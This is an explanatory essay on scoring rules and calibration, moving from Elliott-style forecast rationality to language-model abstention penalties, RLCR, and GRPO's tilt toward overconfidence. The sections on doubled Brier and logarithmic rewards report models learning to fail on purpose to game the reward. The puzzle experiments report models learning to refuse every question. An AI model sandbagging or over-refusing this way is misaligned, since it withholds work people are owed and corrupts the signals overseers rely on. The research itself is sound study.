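Economists often want to interpret forecasts made years ago under incentives nobody recorded. Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann developed a method for this in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). The method applies to forecasts of quantities, such as inflation, rather than probabilities, but the problem is the same.

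The assumed loss from an error of size *e* is α*e*ᵏ if the forecast was too low and (1 − α)*e*ᵏ if it was too high. If α is 0.5, the losses are symmetric. Otherwise, the loss from forecasting too low is α/(1 − α) times the loss from an equal error in the other direction.

When *k* is 1, the estimate of α is the share of forecasts that were too high. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the loss by α per unit if the outcome is above it and increases the loss by 1 − α per unit if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below the forecast with probability α. If 70 of 100 forecasts were too high, the estimate of α is 0.70, which means a forecast that is too low hurts this forecaster about 2.3 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

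When *k* is 2, the estimate of α also depends on the size of the errors. It equals the total of the errors on the high side divided by the total of all errors. Suppose the 70 high forecasts missed by 1 point on average and the 30 low ones by 2 points. Then α is 70/130, or 0.54, and the loss from a low forecast is only about 1.2 times the loss from a high forecast that misses by the same amount. The same record can therefore imply a strong asymmetry or almost none, depending on the assumed value of *k*.

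The method also tests whether the forecaster used her information well. With *k* equal to 1, her forecasts should be too high 70% of the time in all circumstances she could have recognized in advance. If they were too high 90% of the time after inflation had fallen and 50% of the time after it had risen, no single α would fit. Either she ignored useful information or her relative losses from forecasting too high and too low changed. Elliott and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, and found that allowing for asymmetric losses could change whether the forecasts were judged rational.

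Carlos Capistrán used a related approach in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (2008). The Federal Reserve's forecasts were systematically too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high afterwards. If the Fed considered inflation above and below its implicit target equally bad, this bias would mean that it had failed to learn from its errors. Capistrán instead estimated the relative weights on the two that would make the forecasts rational. The Fed appeared to consider inflation below the target worse before Volcker's appointment, and inflation above it worse afterwards. With those weights, Capistrán could no longer reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational.

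A change of priorities under Volcker is plausible, since he became known for his determination to reduce inflation. But inflation mostly rose during the 1970s and fell in the early 1980s. Forecasters who honestly reported their beliefs but were slow to recognize a change in the trend would also have predicted too little inflation in the first period and too much in the second.

Constant errors are even harder to interpret. Suppose inflation is normally distributed around 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point. A forecaster who knows this, but whose costs give an α of 0.70 when *k* is 1, forecasts 3.52%. Another forecaster has symmetric costs but wrongly believes that inflation is centred on 3.52%, so she also forecasts 3.52%. Their records are identical, and Elliott and colleagues' test would accept both as rational with an α of 0.70. That estimate is correct for the first forecaster but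 wrong for the second, whose error comes from her belief rather than her costs.

A change in uncertainty could help distinguish the two forecasters. If the standard deviation doubled, the first would raise her forecast to 4.05% to keep the same protection, while the second would stay at 3.52% if her error were a fixed amount. Changing the consequences of errors while keeping the evidence the same would be a more convincing test, because any change in the forecasts would then be hard to attribute to belief. Researchers can do this with a language model but not with a central bank's past forecasts.

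## Penalties for wrong answers: what they change in a language model

Researchers can change the penalty for a language model's wrong answers without changing the question or what the model has learned about it. They usually use the scoring scheme from the first section, which gives one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus λ for a wrong answer. In theory, a higher λ should make a model decline more questions but leave the probabilities it holds and states unchanged. The actual effect depends heavily on whether researchers describe the penalty in the prompt or apply it during training.

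### When answering is worthwhile

Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score from answering is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = (1 + λ)*p* − λ,

and its score from abstaining is zero. Answering is therefore better when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty (λ) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score from answering at *p* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
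| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 |
| 100 | 99% | −19.20 |

The score doesn't depend on any probability the model states. A model that believes its answer has an 80% chance of being right gets the same score whether it reports 80% or 60%, so the scheme gives it no reason to report its confidence either accurately or inaccurately. It can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by abstaining. The weighted Brier penalty in the first section, by contrast, multiplied the error in the reported number, so a model could lower its expected penalty by shading that number.

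Average confidence can still change with the penalty if researchers average only over the questions a model answers. Suppose a model's beliefs on four questions are 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%. With no penalty it answers all four, and its average confidence is 69%. With a penalty of 3 it answers only the last two, and the average is 88%, although no belief has changed. This rise could hide hedging, which would lower the average. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, avoids the problem by collecting the probability after an exchange in which the prompt told the model never to abstain.

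### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" always scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

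Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of such errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but the errors persist because developers choose methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and the grading favours guessing.

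Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present a later version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first without a scoring rule, and then with an instruction always to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
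|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini ranks higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. GPT-5-mini also tended to decline the questions it was less likely to get right. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 6 points. It got about 9% of these extra answers right, compared with 43% of those it had given without being told to guess.

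### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state how errors will be scored. Their proposed 2025 instruction is to answer only if confidence is above a threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, but the paper prints 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* corrects the error. In a prompt, a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%, so a model with 70% confidence would have to either ignore the stated threshold or accept a lower expected score.

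The 2026 version gives credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors, but the incentives are the same. For example, if we take the scores under a penalty of 3, add 3 to each and divide by 4, a wrong answer scores 0, abstaining scores 0.75 and a right answer scores 1.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Stating the rule also improved all four models' scores under a penalty of 1. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

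The models still answered too often. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score under a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. The scores alone don't show whether the models overestimated their chances or estimated them correctly and failed to follow the rule.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple method for reducing errors: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With no scoring rule stated, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer judged on accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so good performance on such tests may not carry over to everyday use.

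### RiskEval: penalties from 0.1 to 100

In RiskEval, the experiment introduced in the first section, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including small versions of GPT-5, two Gemini Flash models, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still.

The prompt included the scoring rule and a request for a numerical confidence, but not the threshold. A separate model extracted the answer and confidence from each response, and another judged whether the answer was right. The abstention rate and stated confidence barely changed over this range of penalties, although the threshold rises from 9% to 99%.

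The theory predicts flat confidence, but this result is only weak evidence of honesty because a model that ignored the scoring rule would produce it too. The failure is that abstention also stayed flat. A second prompt told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions about whether to answer with an outside rule, which kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). The table shows scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

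| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved every model's score, by between 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the confidence figures often contain useful information that the models don't use. But even with the rule, all ten models scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Much of the gain on this exam could therefore have come from answering fewer questions. The rule helped GPT-5-nano most, and it would have rejected most of that model's answers because their stated confidence was low.

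The confidence figures were also badly calibrated on this exam. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more accurate, the rule raised scores by 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over all penalties.

### Why some prompts work better than others

Other researchers have obtained more abstention from prompts. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, prompted 11 models to maximize their expected reward under penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The models hardly ever abstained on GSM8K and never did on 1,273 medical questions. But on GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still far too low, since a penalty of 100 requires 99% confidence to justify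 answering, and the models' accuracy on GPQA without a penalty ranged from 24% to 74%.

Kalai and colleagues' prompts may have worked better because they stated the threshold, so the model didn't have to calculate it. But the models and questions were also different, which could also explain the result. Some failures happen after a model has recognized the risk. In one of Mohamadi and colleagues' examples, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a question about two salaries was ambiguous and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, but then gave a wrong answer.

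Wording can matter even when the prompt states a threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. A model that barely responds to a threshold in one prompt may therefore still respond when the prompt is worded differently. For their main experiment, the researchers chose the paraphrase that produced the most abstention, so the results don't show how Gemma responds to a typical prompt.

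### Applying the penalty in training

Mohamadi and colleagues' training method, Reinforced Hesitation, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing just as right-or-wrong grading does. Reinforced Hesitation instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and adds a penalty of λ/2 for responses in the wrong format.

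The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. They trained the copies on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, then tested them on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training penalty (λ) | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
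| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems, including many it could have solved.

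We can use the table to check whether the models learned roughly the right thresholds. A problem is worth answering under a penalty of 5 but not under a penalty of 10 if the chance of success is between 83% and 91%. Between these two rows, abstention rises by 21.4 points and right answers fall by 19.0, so about 88% of the additional refusals replaced right answers, which is within the predicted range. The fit is poor between penalties of 1 and 2, where the figure is about 90% instead of the predicted 50% to 67%, but that step involves only 2% of attempts.

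The prompts in the MATH experiment also stated the penalty, so the models were both told about it and trained on it. Another experiment helps separate the two effects. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on penalties drawn at random from the same five values, with the current value in the prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased this model's abstention by only 8 points, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty, 3.6.

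### Universal abstention on logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The model had to work out from their statements which people were lying. Without a penalty, it gave wrong answers to about 15% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models trained with these penalties abstained on about 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

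With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle.

Declining every puzzle isn't the best strategy under a penalty of 20. When Mohamadi and colleagues applied that penalty to the model trained with a penalty of 10, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while declining every puzzle scores zero. Training probably led to universal abstention because early attempts were often wrong or too long, so "I don't know" was the quickest way to avoid large losses. The training algorithm learns by comparing several responses to the same question. Once all of them are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn that answering an easy puzzle would be better.

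A penalty that is safe in theory can therefore stop a model from learning when to answer. We also learn little about the model's beliefs from the resulting refusals. If the model trained with a penalty of 20 declines an easy puzzle, we can't infer that it puts its chance of success below 95%, because it declines everything.

### Do learned refusals lower stated probabilities?

A penalty applied in training changes the model itself by making responses that lost points less likely in future, whereas a penalty stated in a prompt is only a description and isn't enforced. The training effect doesn't depend on giving the model the value of λ, and it can persist when a user's stakes are quite different from those set in training.

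Training with penalties for wrong answers could change only when a model declines to answer, or it might also lower the probabilities the model reports. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving a problem. After training with a penalty of 10, it should decline to answer, because the threshold for answering is 91%, but it should still say 85% if asked for the probability. If training also made its reports more cautious, it might say 60%. That would be a hedged credence, even though the training reward never depended on the probabilities the model stated.

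Stated confidence could also rise. A model trained with a penalty for wrong answers gives fewer answers, and a larger share of them are right. If it learns to associate giving an answer with being right, it may overstate its confidence when a user insists on an answer to a problem it would normally decline.

An abstention may reflect how one attempt went rather than how likely the model is to solve the problem. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to a total of 64 attempts. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. They also examined the wording of 44 abstentions. In 59% of them, the text referred to time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", while only 23% described the puzzle as too hard. A model that has learned to give up early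 may have the same belief about a puzzle as one that has learned to continue.

None of these experiments measured whether learned refusals lower stated probabilities. Mohamadi and colleagues' main results cover right answers, wrong answers and refusals, but not the confidence of the models they trained with penalties. RiskEval recorded stated confidence, but varied the penalty only in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the developers of leading reasoning models have not documented their reward functions, so we cannot work out the answer for current commercial models from their training either.

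## Rewards that act on a model's stated confidence

The penalties in the previous section depended only on whether an answer was right, but trainers can also make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence. As before, *f*(*c*) is the reward for a right answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) is the reward for a wrong one. Well-chosen functions encourage a model both to be right and to state its confidence honestly, while poorly chosen ones can teach it to exaggerate, hedge or answer wrongly on purpose.

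### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward for a right answer

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for right answers. In this scheme, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong answer earns −*c*². If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

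*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

As with the Brier score alone, a model's expected reward is highest when it states its confidence honestly. With a 60% chance of being right, for example, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.32 if it states 80%. An honest model's expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

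Tan and colleagues included RLCR among the schemes they compared. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 (3B) got 66.8% right after training with RLCR and 67.4% after training with a reward for right answers alone. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten ranges of confidence, was 0.024 with RLCR and 0.317 with the other reward. With RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the other reward, which is little better than chance.

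Stated confidence can change even if the reward ignores it. On a set of reading questions, training that rewarded only correct answers raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 42% and its average stated confidence from 81% to 97%. Before this training, the model already tended to state somewhat higher confidence when it was right, so reinforcing right answers may also have reinforced stating high confidence.

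### When failing on purpose pays

Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme never discourages honesty or effort if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

1. The honesty condition from the first section holds: *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) equals *g*′(*c*)/*c* at every confidence. Call this common value *h*(*c*).
2. *h*(*c*) is never positive.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

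The first two conditions make honesty optimal because the expected reward then changes with the stated confidence at the rate (*c* − *p*)*h*(*c*), so it never falls as *c* rises toward *p* and never rises after that. If *h* is always strictly negative, honesty is the only optimum.

The third condition, which concerns effort, is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero. An honest model's expected reward then never falls as its chance of being right rises. That reward changes with the chance of being right at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), which is smallest near zero confidence because *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls.

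Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR breaks the third condition, because a right answer given with zero confidence then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic scheme from the first section also breaks it. The table shows what an honest model expects to earn from a sincere attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all three schemes.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | RLCR with a doubled penalty | Logarithmic scheme |
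|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the doubled penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes RLCR's resistance to this exploit to its bounded Brier penalty, but the doubled penalty is bounded too. The penalty must also be small enough relative to the reward for a right answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* sets such a limit when it extends its proof to other bounded scoring rules.

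Tan and colleagues tested these incentives on reading questions that came with several sources. They removed two sources from each question at random. A question was easy if it kept both relevant sources, medium if it lost one, and hard if it lost both. The table gives Qwen 2.5 (3B)'s accuracy, in percent, on these questions and on two collections of mathematics problems.

| Training reward | Easy reading | Medium reading | Hard reading | DeepMath | BigMath |
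|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 42.4 | 67.4 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| RLCR with a doubled penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| Logarithmic scheme | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 63.4 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave about 16% fewer right answers on the easy reading questions and 54% fewer on the hard ones than it did when only right answers were rewarded. On one question late in training, it gave up in six of eight attempts, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. In the other two, it answered "Hog" with a confidence of 60 or 70. A confidence of 0 is honest for a reply like "Unknown", so the model wasn't misreporting its belief to reduce its risk in those six attempts.

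The model lost little accuracy on BigMath, where it could get about two thirds of the problems right, and all of it on DeepMath, where it could get 42%. This roughly fits the theory, since a wrong answer earns more reward than trying only when the chance of success is below 50% under the doubled penalty, or below about 65% under the logarithmic scheme. But the model kept trying on the hard third of BigMath, where it got about 32% right with or without the doubled penalty. Gemma 4 (E2B), another small model, lost no accuracy under the logarithmic scheme. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will learn the exploit.

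A smaller penalty removes the problem. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithms by 0.19, the model got 20.9% of the hard reading questions right, almost the same as without any penalty. At the lowest confidence it could state, which counted as about 0.5%, a right answer earned 0 and a wrong one earned −0.001, so the model no longer gained by failing on purpose.

### Honest rewards that punish one kind of error more

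We can also build a reward that favors honest reporting from the answer-or-abstain tests in the previous section, where a wrong answer at threshold *t* carries a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). The model states a single confidence, *c*, which automatically enters its answer in every test with a threshold below *c*. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward from each test it enters is (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive only when *t* is below *p*, so the model maximizes its expected total by stating *c* = *p*.

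The trainer can give some thresholds more weight than others without changing this result. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − *t*) and adding up the scores gives RLCR's reward. Weighting every threshold equally gives a reward of *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid puts more weight than RLCR on high thresholds, where a model that overstates its confidence loses most.

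Such schemes range from lenient on overconfidence to lenient on underconfidence. The "Overconfidence-*k*" schemes lie between RLCR and a reward for right answers alone. In them, −*h*(*c*) is proportional to 1/(*c* + 1/*k*), so errors are penalized less at high confidence. The "Underconfidence-*k*" schemes lie between RLCR and the hybrid, and replace *c* with 1 − *c* in that expression. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating a 60% chance.

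| Scheme | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Stating 60% is optimal in every row, although under the first scheme any other number does equally well. A model that could always state exactly the confidence it intended would therefore be honest under the other five schemes. The uneven losses matter when a model sometimes states a different confidence from the one it intended.

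Suppose a model's stated confidence is equally likely to land 20 points above or below its target. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its best target under RLCR is still 60%, because errors in both directions are penalized equally. Under the Brier-log hybrid, the best target is about 52%, because overshooting is penalized more than undershooting. Under Overconfidence-4, it is about 64%. If a model instead cannot tell two questions apart, its best shared report under any of these honest schemes is its average chance of being right on the two.

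Stopping training early can also leave a model's stated confidence biased. Suppose a model starts out stating 95% confidence on questions it gets right 40% of the time. The incentive to lower that number, measured by the slope of the expected reward, is about 0.1 under Overconfidence-1000, 1.1 under RLCR and 11 under the hybrid. We'd therefore expect early stopping to leave the most overconfidence under Overconfidence-1000, even though honest reporting maximizes expected reward under all three.

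Tan and colleagues measured the resulting bias as accuracy minus average confidence. The table shows this bias in percentage points with the sign reversed, so positive figures mean overconfidence.

| Scheme | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, reading | Qwen 3, reading | Gemma 4, reading | Average of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | +31.7 | +54.7 | +37.7 | +58.6 | +45.5 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | +18.3 | +22.9 | +33.3 | +39.3 | +25.8 |
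| Overconfidence-4 | +3.8 | +1.3 | +21.0 | +8.9 | +8.3 |
| RLCR | +2.4 | +6.1 | +15.2 | −6.0 | +4.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4.2 | +5.7 | +16.3 | +1.8 | +4.5 |
| Brier-log hybrid | +0.5 | +4.6 | +17.7 | +1.9 | +5.5 |

The average also covers Qwen 2.5 on DeepMath and on the unmodified reading questions. It excludes a seventh run, Qwen 3 on DeepMath, because more than half of the model's responses were in the wrong format under three of the eight schemes.

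The two schemes at the top of the table clearly left the models more overconfident than the other schemes did. The last three don't show the order the theory predicts. Across all seven runs, the models trained with schemes that are lenient on underconfidence were still overconfident in 18 of 21 results. The most natural explanation is that the models began very overconfident and training didn't remove all of that overconfidence. These rewards could therefore reduce overconfidence, but they rarely produced a model that understated its chances.

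Leaning toward underconfidence also lowered accuracy on DeepMath, where Qwen 2.5 got 26% right under the hybrid and 41% under RLCR. Tan and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty for overconfidence pushes an initially overconfident model toward low-confidence responses. These are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

In some runs on the reading questions, including one with RLCR, stated confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of training steps while accuracy improved. The written explanations often expressed high confidence, so the model had probably misread the scale as 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. Someone who saw only the numbers could have mistaken this for extreme hedging. Tan and colleagues excluded these runs and repeated them.

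### How GRPO tilts an honest reward

The learning algorithm can change the incentive even when the reward is proper. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model becomes more likely to give responses that scored above the group's average.

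The division causes trouble when a model forecasts an uncertain event, because every forecast in a group faces the same outcome. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. GRPO divides by σ₁ in the first case and by σ₀ in the second. If the event has probability *p*, the average encouragement for a report *r* is then approximately

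*p*(*S*₁(*r*) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − *p*)(*S*₀(*r*) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where *S*₁(*r*) and *S*₀(*r*) are the rewards for that report in the two cases, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average rewards.

This is the weighted score from the first section, with weights of 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀. The report that training now favours has odds of

*r*/(1 − *r*) = (σ₀/σ₁) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

So the weight ratio is σ₀/σ₁, and it depends on the model's own reports rather than on anyone's stakes.

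When the reports in a group are close together, this weight ratio is about *m*/(1 − *m*), the odds of the typical report *m*. By the first of Tan and colleagues' conditions, a small change in a report near *m* changes the reward in proportion to 1 − *m* if the event happens and to *m* if it doesn't. The two standard deviations are therefore in the same proportion. The approximation holds for any smooth, strictly proper score.

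Suppose the event has a 70% chance and the model's reports cluster around 70%. The weight ratio is 2.33, which multiplies the odds from 2.33 to 5.44 and moves the favoured report to 84%. If the reports then move to 84%, the favoured report rises to 93%, and if they move again, it rises to 97%. Reports on an event with a 30% chance fall toward zero in the same way. The favoured report stays in place only when the event's chance is exactly 50%.

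In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this pattern in an experiment with known probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own chance of a "yes". They then trained a minimal model to choose a probability between 1% and 99%, using the logarithmic score as the reward. After training with GRPO, the model reported 99% for every category with a chance above one half and 1% for every category with a chance below it.

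The second experiment used real data on whether disturbing one gene in a cell strongly affects the activity of others. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had to state the probability of a strong effect.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |

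Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, hardly changed, because the tilt pushes reports away from 50% without moving them across it. A trainer who checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

The derivation applies less directly when a model rates its own answers. A group can then contain both right and wrong answers, which don't get separate weights because GRPO divides all their rewards by the same number. Tan and colleagues removed this division, so it can't explain the overconfidence in their results.

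### Tilts with more than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis in October 2026 to events with several possible outcomes. If *q*ₖ is the probability of outcome *k* given the evidence the model has gathered, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, GRPO in effect trains the model toward

(*q*ₖ/σₖ) / (sum of *q*ⱼ/σⱼ over all outcomes).

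This holds for large groups if we ignore the small constant that GRPO adds to each standard deviation. The target equals the true probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal. Otherwise, it can be too extreme or too even, or it can shift probability from one outcome to another.

For example, suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Half of the model's reports give them 60%, 20% and 20%, and the other half give them 40%, 40% and 20%. Under the Brier score, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.16 when the first candidate wins, 0.24 when the second wins and 0.04 when the third wins. Dividing each candidate's chance by its standard deviation and rescaling gives targets of 33%, 13% and 53%. The third candidate's target rises from 20% to 53% because every report gives that candidate the same probability, so the reward varies little when that candidate wins.

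A tilt toward caution can also occur with two outcomes. If an event has a 70% chance but the model's reports cluster around 30%, the weight ratio is 0.43 and the favoured report is 50%. This caution is temporary, because the favoured report rises as the model's reports rise and eventually passes 70%.

In practice, Ye and colleagues saw only reports that were too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search news articles and forecast events from Polymarket, with and without the division. The division worsened both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, whichever was used as the reward, but the model's top choice was right about as often. The division mainly hurt the model's calibration rather than its ability to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

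Their full system, AlphaBet, omits the division and scores forecasts of the same event on several dates before it resolves. On 230 test events, it reduced the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models identical sets of articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Articles found by the trained model improved the scores of several models by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, which a proper reward should encourage if the algorithm does not distort that reward.

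### Preference training and confident wording

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty, the reward model will learn to do the same.

Even a slight preference among raters for unhedged answers can greatly reduce how often a model hedges. Suppose raters choose "The answer is X" over "The answer is probably X" 60% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first, so the plain version scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. Training usually balances this score against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has weight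 β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the plain wording by *e* raised to the power 0.41/β. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, and a model that used to hedge half of its answers would hedge fewer than 2% of them, whether or not the answers were right.

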